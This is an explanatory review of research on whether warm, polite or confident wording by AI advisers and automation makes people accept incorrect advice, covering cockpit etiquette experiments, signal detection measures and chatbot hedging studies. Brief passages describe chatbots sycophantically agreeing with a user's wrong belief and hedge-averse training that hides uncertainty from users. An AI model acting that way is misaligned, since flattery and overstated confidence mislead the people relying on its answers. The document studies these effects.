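# Whether warm phrasing makes users accept incorrect AI advice

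## What it means for tone to make people accept wrong advice

Chatbots and other AI advisers can give the same advice plainly, cheerfully, confidently or hesitantly. Since the early 2000s, researchers in psychology and engineering have tested whether tone changes what people do with the advice, first with automation in simulated cockpits and more recently with chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT. An adviser that is usually right is still sometimes wrong, and users often cannot tell when. The concern is that a friendly tone might make them worse at distinguishing good advice from bad. It might instead make them readier to accept all advice, which would be a different problem and, in some settings, not a problem.

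Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people a handful of hard factual questions. One was which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The correct answer is Colombia, but some participants saw a chatbot answer Venezuela. A neutral version of that reply reads roughly, "Venezuela has the second-highest plant biodiversity in South America, after Brazil," with links to sources. The researchers had a chatbot rewrite the neutral reply to make it warm. The warm version opened with "Amazing question!", added emotional words and emojis, and closed with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. Both versions give the same wrong answer, and the added words contain no information about Venezuela's plants, so if more people choose Venezuela after reading the warm reply, the tone is responsible.

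### Warmth and its neighbours

That inference holds only if tone is the one thing that differs, and several other qualities tend to travel with warmth.

Social psychologists usually describe warmth with the stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues proposed in 2002. In this model, people judge strangers and social groups on two dimensions, warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they can act on their intentions). Researchers have since applied the model to machines. An adviser's warmth is how friendly and well-meaning it seems, and its perceived competence is how able and knowledgeable it seems, whatever its real accuracy. A brusque surgeon can seem competent without seeming warm, and a friendly person can give bad directions.

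Expressed confidence is how certain the wording sounds. "I'm certain it's Venezuela" and "I'm not sure, but I think it's Venezuela" give the same answer, but the hedge also gives the reader some information about the chance of error. If an adviser hedges more often when it is wrong, readers have good reason to heed the hedges. "Amazing question!" gives them no such information, because the chatbot puts it before right and wrong answers alike. Experiments on confident wording and on warm wording both keep the recommended answer the same, but only those on confident wording vary something that can help readers judge whether it is right.

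Human-likeness is also distinct from warmth, since a chatbot can have a name and a face and say "I" while being cold. Experimenters often change both together, though. Yazan and colleagues instructed their warm chatbot to be friendly and to use "human-like language", so either instruction could in principle cause an effect of their warm condition.

Warm tone is most often confused with sycophancy, which means agreeing with or validating the user at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a user writes that they have always believed the answer was Venezuela, and the chatbot, which would otherwise have answered Colombia, agrees. The advice itself has changed, and it would have changed just as much if the chatbot had replied with a curt "Correct." Sycophancy is therefore a matter of content rather than tone, although praise for the question is a borderline case because it flatters the user without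 affecting the claim. In real products, warmth and sycophancy may well occur together. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites evidence that training a model to show surface warmth can lower its accuracy and make it more sycophantic. To isolate the effect of tone, an experimenter has to keep the answer fixed, as the rewriting procedure does.

A chatbot labeled "neutral" can still seem warm to users. Researchers normally run a manipulation check, a test of whether participants noticed the intended difference. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants rated the warm chatbot's warmth at an average of 5.66 on a seven-point scale and the neutral chatbot's at 4.78. The difference is clear, but even the neutral chatbot scored above the midpoint. A small effect in a comparison like this, between a warm adviser and a somewhat warmer one, does not rule out a larger effect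 between a friendly adviser and a cold one.

### Trust and reliance

The easiest way to study the effect of tone is to show people a chatbot and ask how much they trust it. Their answers measure reported trust, which is different from whether the tone makes them accept wrong advice.

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by the engineers Lee and See, is the standard reference on how trust relates to reliance. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the agent provides. The review links the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour unless circumstances prevent it, as they often do. In Lee and See's words, trust "guides,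 but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may trust it but have more confidence in their own manual control.

Studies have found a gap between people's attitudes towards automation and their behaviour. Lee and See describe research in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, then abandoned the automated aids more readily. In another experiment they review, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while the rest caught 18.7%, the opposite of what the scores would suggest.

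Trust ratings can be strongly linked to whether people accept advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had medical doctors diagnose a series of patients with help from a simulated AI and rate their trust in it after each case. In cases where the doctor had first reached a different diagnosis from the AI, doctors accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses when trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers did not set the level of trust themselves, so other things may have varied with it.

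But the same figures show that a trust rating cannot settle whether tone does harm, because higher trust went with more errors of one kind and fewer of the other. If a warm voice raises the average rating by a point and users then accept more advice, the rating still doesn't show whether the extra advice they accepted was right, wrong or a mix. Lee and See name two properties that the rating doesn't measure. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's real capability, and resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between more and less capable systems. A rise in trust improves calibration if people were too wary to begin with, but it does not improve resolution.

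Trust questionnaires are also hard to interpret because many studies give them after the task, when participants already know what they decided. *Personalized to Persuade* measured people's confidence in a panel of experts both before and after the conversation, and even then warmth changed their stated confidence without detectably changing what they decided.

### Counting what people do

Behavioural measures avoid the problem, but there are several, and researchers sometimes use the same name for different measures. They differ mainly in whether the researcher has to collect the user's first answer before showing the advice, and whether the researcher has to know the right answer.

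| Measure | What the researcher counts | Needs a first answer? | Needs a known right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answers that match the adviser's, right or wrong | No | No |
| Final accuracy | Final answers that are right | No | Yes |
| Overreliance | Wrong advice that people accept | Sometimes | Yes |
| Underreliance | Right advice that people reject | Sometimes | Yes |
| Switch fraction | Of the first answers that differ from the advice, the share that people change to match it | Yes | No |
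| Weight on advice | How far a numerical estimate moves towards the advice | Yes | No |
| Verification | Checks against another source before deciding | No | No |

On a yes/no question, a participant who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer necessarily picks the right one. *The Decision to Verify* offered four options per question: the right answer, the chatbot's wrong answer and two plausible distractors. A participant who distrusts the chatbot's answer of "Venezuela" can still pick another wrong country. A tone that changes how often participants agree with wrong answers therefore may not change accuracy by the same amount.

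A person's answer before seeing the AI's advice matters most when measuring overreliance. Under the traditional definition, which *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) presents alongside alternatives, anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer has overrelied, even if they believed it before seeing the advice. Newer measures compare first and final decisions to separate people who gave up a right answer for wrong advice from people who were wrong all along. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own decision, because there is no reliance to measure when the two match.

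Asking participants for a first answer makes them commit to it, and few people who consult a chatbot at home write down their own guess beforehand. Experiments that skip this step are closer to ordinary use, but they count people who already believed the wrong answer as having accepted the advice. Random assignment solves much of this problem, because people who already believed the answer was Venezuela should be equally common in the warm and neutral groups. Including these people still dilutes the effect, since tone cannot persuade someone who already agrees.

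The switch fraction is practical because it can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. Yazan and colleagues chose a measure of this type for a made-up public budget on which neither the experts nor the AI could be right or wrong. The drawback is that a switch fraction can show that a tone influences people but not that it misleads them.

For numerical estimates, researchers commonly use the judge–advisor system, in which a person (the judge) makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate. According to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), the most common measure in this tradition is the weight of advice:

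weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Say someone guesses that a country has 10,000 plant species, hears 30,000 from the adviser and settles on 15,000. They have moved 5,000 of the 20,000 between their guess and the advice, a weight of 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it outright gives 1. If the advice equals the first guess, the distance is zero, so the weight can't be calculated and the researcher has to drop the case. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes the figure as a relative adjustment. Whether a weight of 0.25 is too low or too high depends on how good the adviser is.

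Verification is checking an answer against another source before deciding. Earlier work mostly asked people whether they had looked anything up. Yazan and colleagues instead had participants install a browser extension that recorded the pages they opened, so the researchers could count checks and separate AI sources from ordinary websites. Tone could plausibly do harm by reducing checking, but checking does not guarantee a better answer. They cite five experiments on false news in which searching online made people more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

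### Accepting more, or telling apart less well

None of these measures alone separates a general readiness to accept advice from a weakened ability to tell right from wrong. Signal detection theory does this by measuring the first as bias and the second as sensitivity. The theory dates from the 1950s and was first used to study perception, for example in tests where a listener has to report whether a faint tone was present. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, call the separation of bias and sensitivity the theory's major contribution to psychology. They illustrate a similar problem with hypnosis, which sometimes helps people recall more true events but also leads them to report more events that never happened. Counting only correct memories would suggest better memory, when hypnotised people may simply have become more willing to report memories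 they are unsure of.

Applied to advice, the theory assumes that every answer leaves the reader with some impression of how plausible it is. Right answers seem more plausible on average, but the impressions overlap, and a slick wrong answer can beat a clumsy right one. The reader accepts whatever exceeds some threshold. Let H be the share of right advice that people accept and F the share of wrong advice that they accept. Then

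d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discrimination, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average plausibility of right answers and that of wrong ones. When d′ is zero, people accept both equally often. Acceptance bias, c, is negative when people lean towards accepting, positive when they lean towards rejecting, and zero when they lean neither way. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to human decisions made with AI advice. It builds on *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024), which treated spotting faulty AI output as a detection problem.

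To illustrate the formulas, suppose users of a neutral chatbot accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With warm version A, they accept 88% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones. With warm version B, they accept 80% and 53%. The last two columns give the share of correct decisions on a yes/no question, where a user who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one.

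| | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c | Correct decisions, half the advice right | Correct decisions, 90% of the advice right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 | 70% | 78% |
| Warm version A | 88% | 53% | 1.10 | −0.63 | 67.5% | 83.9% |
| Warm version B | 80% | 53% | 0.77 | −0.46 | 63.5% | 76.7% |

An experimenter who tested only wrong answers would find that overreliance rose from 40% to 53% with both warm versions, and would probably report that warmth makes people gullible. That is fair for version B, whose users lost some of their ability to tell good answers from bad (their bias shifted a little too) and do worse than the neutral group however good the chatbot is. But it is misleading for version A, because its users can still tell good answers from bad as well as the neutral group can. They accept more of both, so whether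 warmth hurts them depends on how often the chatbot is right.

Version A's users answer correctly 88% of the time when the advice is right and 47% of the time when it is wrong. If half the advice is wrong, they average 67.5%, slightly below the neutral group's 70%. If 90% of the advice is right, the extra right answers they accept far outnumber the extra wrong ones, and they score about 84%, compared with 78% for the neutral group. The two groups score the same when the chatbot is right about 62% of the time.

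That figure assumes both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, which is often untrue. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, version A does net harm until the chatbot is right about 94% of the time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the point in general terms, describing overreliance as a threshold for accepting advice that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. A friendly tone that is harmless in a trivia app could be dangerous in a dosing calculator with the same accuracy and users.

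How far people are from the best threshold for accepting advice has to be measured. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions about subjects such as skin lesions, deepfake videos and news headlines. The AI was right 77% of the time overall. When it contradicted a person's own view, people accepted its advice only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own view 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of roughly 0.43 and a c of roughly +0.63, which means people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to accept either. In one dataset, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and unaided people were 51% accurate, so people would have done much better by accepting more of the advice. Most of the advice in the ten datasets came as bare labels or probabilities, so these figures don't measure the effect of tone. But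 they do show that we can't assume people would make worse decisions if they accepted advice more readily.

Guo and colleagues make a similar separation by a different method, and use it to criticise how researchers usually define appropriate reliance, as accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. That definition can lead to contradictory diagnoses. Someone who does better with an AI than alone, but worse than the AI by itself, seems to rely on it too little, yet most of their errors may come from accepting the AI's mistakes, which suggests they rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues propose comparing the real person with an ideal decision-maker who must accept the same overall share of the AI's advice but picks the best occasions for doing so. The gap between the two measures the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad, and any further gap between this ideal and one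 who is free to choose the share measures the loss from relying too much or too little. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related criticism of interface studies, that accuracy and agreement scores can stay level while the threshold for evidence changes.

The signal-detection figures measure discrimination and bias separately only if plausibility follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong answers. Stanislaw and Todorov note that researchers cannot test this assumption with accept-or-reject data and need graded confidence ratings. The conclusion can also depend on the scale. If discrimination is measured as H minus F, the neutral group scores 40 points, version A 35 and version B 27, so by this measure version A also reduced discrimination. Stanislaw and Todorov count this subtraction among the measures that mix bias with sensitivity, which is a good reason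 to prefer d′, but a claimed loss of discrimination is safer when it appears on both scales, as version B's does.

The small number of answers per person is another obstacle. Each participant in *The Decision to Verify* saw three right and three wrong answers. Someone who accepts all three right ones has an H of 100%, and z(1) is infinite. For short tests, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a common correction that adds one half to the count of acceptances and one to the number of answers, turning three out of three into 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. That makes the calculation possible, but no correction can recover much about an individual from six answers. Studies with so few answers per person can compare groups, but they need many participants to tell a version A from a version B.

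### Why warmth might work, and why it might backfire

Theorists disagree on what to expect, and their predictions differ in more than size.

The elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, describes two ways people change their minds. On the central route they weigh the arguments, and the change tends to last. On the peripheral route they rely on surface cues, such as whether the speaker is likeable, and the change tends to fade. Greetings and emojis are surface cues. If warmth serves as a shortcut that replaces scrutiny, the model predicts that people will check advice less and be worse at telling correct advice from incorrect, especially when they know little about the topic or care little about the result. Lee and See described something similar before today's chatbots existed. They argued that trust depends on feeling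 and loose analogy as well as analysis, and warned that good computer "etiquette" could produce misplaced trust if people took manners as a sign of capability.

That warning also suggests that warmth could work through perceived competence. A pleasant adviser may seem more competent, much as a courteous doctor does. People would then accept more of its answers, right or wrong, as with version A, and would rate its competence higher. But the stereotype content model treats warmth and competence as separate dimensions, and warmth could instead make an adviser seem less competent. Yazan and colleagues, in the budget study, cite findings that emoticons in formal settings lower perceived competence without adding warmth, and that people who want an accurate answer find cold, competent sources more persuasive than warm, incompetent ones.

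Praise may also make people suspicious. Someone told that their question is amazing may wonder what the speaker wants from them. *Personalized to Persuade* offers this as one possible explanation, which it did not test, for why a warm assistant in its experiment persuaded people less than a neutral one. Suspicious readers should accept less of both correct and incorrect advice, and if suspicion makes them look more closely, they might also get better at telling the two apart.

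These mechanisms can each affect different people in the same experiment. A warm reply might make incurious readers less careful and wary readers more suspicious, so the average effect could be near zero even though the warmth changed how both groups behaved.

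## Polite and rude automation in simulators, 2004 to 2024

Research on machine etiquette began with Miller (2000), *Rules of Etiquette, or How a Mannerly AUI should Comport Itself*, which criticized adaptive user interfaces (AUIs), programs that adjust themselves to what the user seems to need. Christopher Miller, then a researcher at Honeywell, thought too many of them behaved like small children, who interrupt adults to show off and carry on long after the trick has stopped being useful. In Miller's own work, pilots who tried early versions of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an assistant for helicopter crews, had found that it offered help far too readily.

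Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call the remedy automation etiquette. Miller later defined etiquette as the roles and acceptable behaviour of everyone in a shared social setting, which let each participant predict what the others will do. Politeness is one kind of etiquette, used to soften a slight or an imposition. An alarm that displays "please" during a landing is polite, but it still has bad etiquette if the message could have waited. Experimenters have used "etiquette" to mean both politeness and the broader concept, which may explain much of the disagreement between their results.

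### The engine-fault experiment

Later work starts from Parasuraman and Miller's *Trust and etiquette in high-criticality automated systems* (2004). Its 16 participants, some of them general aviation pilots and some non-pilots, diagnosed engine malfunctions in a simulated cockpit. An automated aid gave them information and advice about each fault. The aid was the kind of alerting system that modern aircraft carry, not a talking character with a face.

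Parasuraman and Miller varied both the aid's reliability, which was either 80% or 60%, and its etiquette, which was either good or poor. The aid with poor etiquette interrupted participants and pressed them to hurry, while the one with good etiquette did neither. The researchers measured how well participants diagnosed the faults and asked them how much they trusted the aid. Because the study tested every combination of etiquette and reliability, the researchers could separate the two effects and compare their sizes.

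Participants in the cockpit simulator did better with the polite aid than with the rude one, and trusted it more. The polite aid with 60% reliability nearly matched the rude aid with 80% reliability.

That result is encouraging for designers, but the trust ratings are less so. Participants trusted an aid that was wrong four times in ten about as much as one that was wrong twice in ten. This could be the misplaced trust that Lee and See warned about the same year. It could also be harmless, since participants performed about equally well with both aids and may have trusted any aid they performed well with.

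A better overall score with the polite aid doesn't show that participants caught more of its mistakes, and they could even have caught fewer. Suppose an aid is right about six faults out of ten, and that an operator who rejects wrong advice goes on to find the real fault, while one who rejects right advice misses it. One operator accepts all six right diagnoses and rejects one of the four wrong ones. Another accepts only four of the right diagnoses but rejects three of the wrong ones. Both diagnose seven faults out of ten correctly, though the first accepted wrong advice three times and the second only once.

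Interruptions might also explain the result, because they use up attention. Someone dealing with a pushy aid has less time to read the engine instruments, whatever they think of the aid. *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2012) describes a wearable system for foot soldiers that estimated mental workload from brain and heart sensors. When the wearer was overloaded, the system turned low-priority radio messages into text for reading later and announced the important ones more loudly. This improved overloaded participants' performance on their main task but reduced their awareness of the secondary tasks. Both effects came from which messages reached people and when, without any change of tone, so neither warmth nor trust is needed to explain them.

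### A friendly voice in place of a patient one

Five years after the engine-fault study, Raja Parasuraman worked on an experiment that varied an automated assistant's tone of voice, *Could you be a little nicer?* (de Visser, Shaw and colleagues, 2009). In a firefighting simulation, 14 people monitored a group of unmanned vehicles and sent them to rescue locations on request. The assistant recommended a vehicle for each request in either a friendly or a rude tone, and was again either 80% or 60% reliable.

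This time participants were more accurate with the rude voice. The researchers also asked questions during the task to test situation awareness, meaning how well participants kept track of what was happening. It was lower with the friendly, 60% reliable assistant than in any of the other three conditions. This is the early result closest to the worry about warm chatbots, because people seem to have lost track of the situation with the assistant they most needed to watch. But losing track of a fire is different from accepting a bad recommendation, and de Visser and colleagues described the results as preliminary.

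### The Clemson experiment

In a master's thesis at Clemson University, *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, Guyton (2021) aimed to repeat the 2004 result with a much larger sample and to see whether it also held for everyday tasks. Guyton recruited 208 undergraduates, who took part online from home, and analysed the data from 204.

Each participant did one of two versions of the same task. In the taxi version, they saw a street map with up to six customers and six taxis and had ten seconds to pick the closest pair. The battlefield version replaced the customers with enemy units and the taxis with friendly units to make the task feel more serious, and participants rated it as somewhat more critical. An automated aid listed possible pairs beside the map. In half the trials the list was in random order, so participants had to search it for the shortest distance.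 In the other half the aid sorted the list from best to worst, so participants could take the top entry. Researchers call the first kind of help information analysis, or stage 2 automation, and the second decision support, or stage 3. The aid's calculations were right either 80% or 60% of the time, and every participant worked through all four combinations of list order and accuracy in blocks of 50 trials.

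The automation was polite or rude in a line of feedback after each answer. With good etiquette, participants read messages such as "great job, you matched the best pair, keep it up" when they were right, and an apology and encouragement when they were wrong. With bad etiquette, they read only "correct answer" when they were right, and something like "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare" when they were wrong. The polite version showed praise in green, and the rude version showed blame in red with an exclamation mark. In a pilot test, 13 people rated the good-etiquette messages as significantly more polite.

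Guyton expected politeness to improve performance. The main differences went the other way.

| Measure | Good etiquette | Bad etiquette |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches, taxi task | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| Correct matches, battlefield task | 65.6% | 65.3% |
| Correct matches with the sorted list, both tasks | 71.1% | 73.6% |
| "To what extent do you rely on" the aid, sorted list (10 to 100) | 53.0 | 59.8 |
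| Confidence in succeeding without the aid (10 to 100) | 66.7 | 62.8 |
| Workload (sum of six ratings) | 352 | 369 |

Overall trust, the sum of four ratings, was practically the same with both kinds of feedback. The thesis nevertheless reports higher trust in the polite automation on one of the four questions, which asked how confident participants were that they could succeed *without* the aid. A high answer expresses self-confidence, which if anything gives a person less reason to rely on the machine. On this reading, participants who received praise felt more capable alone, which fits with their saying that they used the sorted list less when they had it.

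Guyton, Pak and Rovira published the experiment in 2024 as *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance*, reporting that bad etiquette could increase both reliance and automation bias, while raising workload and lowering self-confidence. Automation bias is the habit of using a machine's output as a shortcut instead of working the problem out. Spain and Bliss give an example unrelated to etiquette in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*. Their participants searched blurry radar images for a hidden target with the help of a detection aid that rated its own confidence. When the aid gave a rating of 50%, participants who had been told it was an advanced expert system reported a target in 68% of the images that had none, compared with 58% for those who believed it was obsolete.

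The extra reliance in the Clemson experiment improved performance in the most capable condition, where the sorted list was 80% reliable. A rough estimate shows why it would help only there. Participants found the right pair 60% of the time with the unsorted list, which is a fair guess at their accuracy with little help. Following a sorted list that is right 80% of the time would raise their chance of being right on a decision from 60% to 80%, so if rude feedback led them to follow it on one extra decision in ten, their overall accuracy would rise by two points. Following a sorted list that is right only 60% of the time would not improve their accuracy.

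In that calculation, rudeness makes users accept more recommendations, both right and wrong, without changing how well they spot the wrong ones. People worry that warmth has this effect, as it did for the users of warm version A in the earlier example.

The differences in accuracy in the Clemson thesis are small, and etiquette accounted for only 1 or 2% of the variation between scores. Its statistical tests have about 820 degrees of freedom, a figure that reflects the number of independent observations, but there were only 204 participants. The tests therefore appear to count each person's four blocks as if four different people had done them. Scores from one person tend to resemble each other, so counting them separately makes a difference between two groups of people look more certain than it is. Some of these results might not be statistically significant in a stricter analysis.

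### Why the results conflict

Results favoured the polite machine in the 2004 study and the rude one in the 2009 and 2021 studies. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin note in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* that other attempts to reproduce the benefits of politeness for trust have also had mixed results, and that the 2004 paper did not explain its results.

They suggest that the effect of politeness may depend on the stage of automation. They classify the 2004 engine aid as stage 2, and the Clemson participants did better with rude feedback only at stage 3. This can explain a reversal at stage 3, but not the original finding. If stage alone explained the results, the unsorted list, which was stage 2, should have reproduced the 2004 benefit of politeness, but politeness made no detectable difference to accuracy at that stage.

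Pak and colleagues repeat three explanations from the Clemson work for why rudeness would increase reliance. Rude feedback may lower people's confidence in managing alone, make the task feel so demanding that they want help, or put them on alert. The second explanation fits the thesis's own figures least well. The higher workload appeared only in the battlefield task, and the higher accuracy only in the taxi task. If feeling overloaded had driven people to use the aid and so improved their scores, both effects should have appeared in the same task.

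The alertness explanation has a similar problem. Guyton suggests that a sharp red message may have made participants more alert, or made them want to beat the machine. But closer attention should help most when people have to search the list themselves, and politeness made no difference there. Response times didn't differ either. The thesis does report that rude feedback improved performance on a side task, watching for a name on the screen, but Guyton dropped 156 participants from that analysis because they ignored the task, which left about a dozen in each group.

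Self-confidence is the remaining explanation and fits best. Lee and See had already named it as a reason people don't use automation they trust, and being told "great job" 30 times in a block could well make people surer of themselves. This is still a guess, because Guyton did not test whether the change in confidence caused the change in reliance. The study also had no neutral feedback for comparison, so it is unclear whether praise reduced reliance on the aid or blame increased it.

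Sample size probably explains part of the conflict too. With 16 people in one study and 14 in another, a few unusual participants can shift the average a lot, and small studies that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it. That alone is reason for some suspicion of the idea that politeness can matter as much as a 20-point difference in reliability. The participants also differed. Aviation people in a simulator may have firm expectations of how cockpit equipment should behave, while students earning course credit at home have none about a taxi-dispatching program.

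The simplest explanation for the different results is that these experiments tested different things. The engine aid either waited for people or interrupted them while they were thinking. The firefighting assistant gave its recommendations in a pleasant or unpleasant voice. The Clemson program praised or blamed people for decisions they had already made, and its recommendations were worded the same in both conditions. People can work better when a machine doesn't interrupt them and also rely on it less after it has praised them, so the findings don't contradict each other.

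Of the three studies, only the firefighting one, which is the smallest, resembles using a chatbot that opens its answer with a cheerful greeting. In the Clemson experiment, participants learned within seconds whether each answer was right, so they had 50 chances per block to find out how far to trust the aid. People who ask a chatbot about plant biodiversity rarely find out whether the answer was right. Guyton acknowledged that feedback after the decision is probably a weak way to test manners, and recommended that future experiments put the polite or rude wording in the message people read before they decide.

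## Confident and hesitant wording, from human advisers to chatbots

Experiments on confident wording have long put it in the advice itself, as Guyton wanted for politeness. The early experiments used human advisers, and later ones used chatbots. Their results need to be interpreted differently from those on politeness, because an adviser's confidence can be a useful clue to whether the advice is right.

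### Why people heed a confident adviser

Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of assuming that a more confident adviser is better informed. Thomas and McFadyen proposed the idea in 1995 using game theory. Price and Stone, unaware of this work, used the same name in 2004 when they found that people preferred overconfident financial advisers. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, give the example of two friends choosing a restaurant. One has heard from her sister that the Thai place is better, and the other knows nothing about either restaurant. She will probably state her preference more firmly, so he does well to defer to her even if she never explains it.

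Deferring works here because people tend to sound more confident when they know more, and because both friends want the same outcome. A used-car dealer's confidence deserves less weight, since the dealer profits from a sale even if the car is in bad condition.

Pulford and colleagues tested the confidence heuristic with pairs of students who had to pick a suspect from nine photographs. One student had a police-style composite picture that closely resembled the suspect, and the other had one that resembled nobody in particular. They could talk but not show each other the pictures. The better-informed student tended to be more confident and to persuade the other. In a later experiment, pairs typed messages instead of meeting face to face, much as people usually do with chatbots. The effect was similar, which suggests that words are enough to convey confidence.

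The original judge–adviser experiments, by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995 and Sniezek and Van Swol in 2001, also found that confident advisers were more persuasive. But as Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility*, the advisers in such studies were real people whose confidence often correlated with their accuracy, so the judges may have been right to listen to them. An experimenter has to set confidence and accuracy separately to find out how judges respond when confidence doesn't indicate accuracy.

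Sah and colleagues asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs. A fictional adviser gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level, which averaged 95% for some participants and 30% for others. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. Confidence helped the accurate advisers, but confident advisers who were repeatedly wrong received low credibility ratings. In a second study, feedback was either unavailable or had to be bought. Confident advisers then had more influence whether or not they were accurate, and people were less interested in buying an adviser's track record when the adviser was more confident.

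The second study is closer to everyday chatbot use, and it suggests that confident wording can discourage checking. According to *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*, people can also learn how accurate an adviser is without feedback by noticing how often the advice agrees with opinions they already hold firmly, provided that they and the adviser make independent errors. This is little help to someone who asks about a subject because they know nothing about it.

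The heuristic isn't universal, either. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

### How much a chatbot's hedges reveal

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how well language models' wording tracks their accuracy. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%. These figures imply an overall error rate of about 44%. A hedge should therefore make a reader considerably more doubtful, while the lack of one is only slightly reassuring. A greeting that comes before every answer leaves the chance of error at 44%, but people may respond to it anyway. *Rel-A.I* (2024) tested whether they do.

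Three quarters of the wrong answers carried no hedge, which limits how useful the hedges could be. If you pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one has a 56% chance of sounding more certain, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. Researchers call the 56% figure the area under the curve, or AUC. It measures how well the wording separates right answers from wrong ones, without requiring a cutoff between certain and uncertain.

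The models' internal signals are a better guide to whether an answer is right. Researchers can estimate how likely an answer is to be correct from the probabilities a model assigns to the words it could produce, among other methods. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews such estimates and finds AUCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Much of the available information about likely errors therefore never reaches the user.

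Training may be part of the reason. Developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined one such scoring model. The model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident phrases 0.82 and hesitant phrases −1.86. In the human comparisons used to train it, hedges were slightly more common in the answers people rejected (5.02%) than in those they chose (4.47%).

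### Which phrases people rely on

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people respond to the phrases. Their participants played a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries with an AI agent named Marvin. In the first experiment, 25 people saw only the start of each reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose either to rely on Marvin or to look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time after both confident phrases and plain statements, such as "The answer is...". They chose to look the answer up after about 90% of hesitant phrases.

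People therefore seem to take a plain statement as a confident one. The neutral reply about Venezuela's plants was already confident in this sense, and so was the warm version. Because participants never saw the answers, their choices isolate the effect of the phrases unusually well, but may also exaggerate how much wording matters when people have an answer to judge.

Three further experiments each had 25 new participants, who saw Marvin's full answers and got feedback over 50 rounds. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. Marvin was right half the time. When confident phrases always came with right answers and hesitant phrases with wrong ones, participants soon relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hesitant ones.

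Another group saw five confidently worded wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and relied on 73% of them. In the remaining 30 rounds, the wording again always matched whether the answer was right, but the group made the right decision only 86% of the time. A third group saw five hesitantly worded right answers instead. They did worse at first, at 66%, but reached 98% once the wording became reliable. Misplaced confidence seems to have had a more lasting effect, though the groups were small. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones, which probably makes people look better at reading hedges than they are.

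### Knowing an answer is doubtful without having a better one

Zhou and colleagues wrote Marvin's phrases for their game. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) instead used explanations generated by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked 301 people how likely each answer was to be right. All three models have since been superseded.

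When people read the models' normal explanations, they generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers to multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs of about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities reached AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap.

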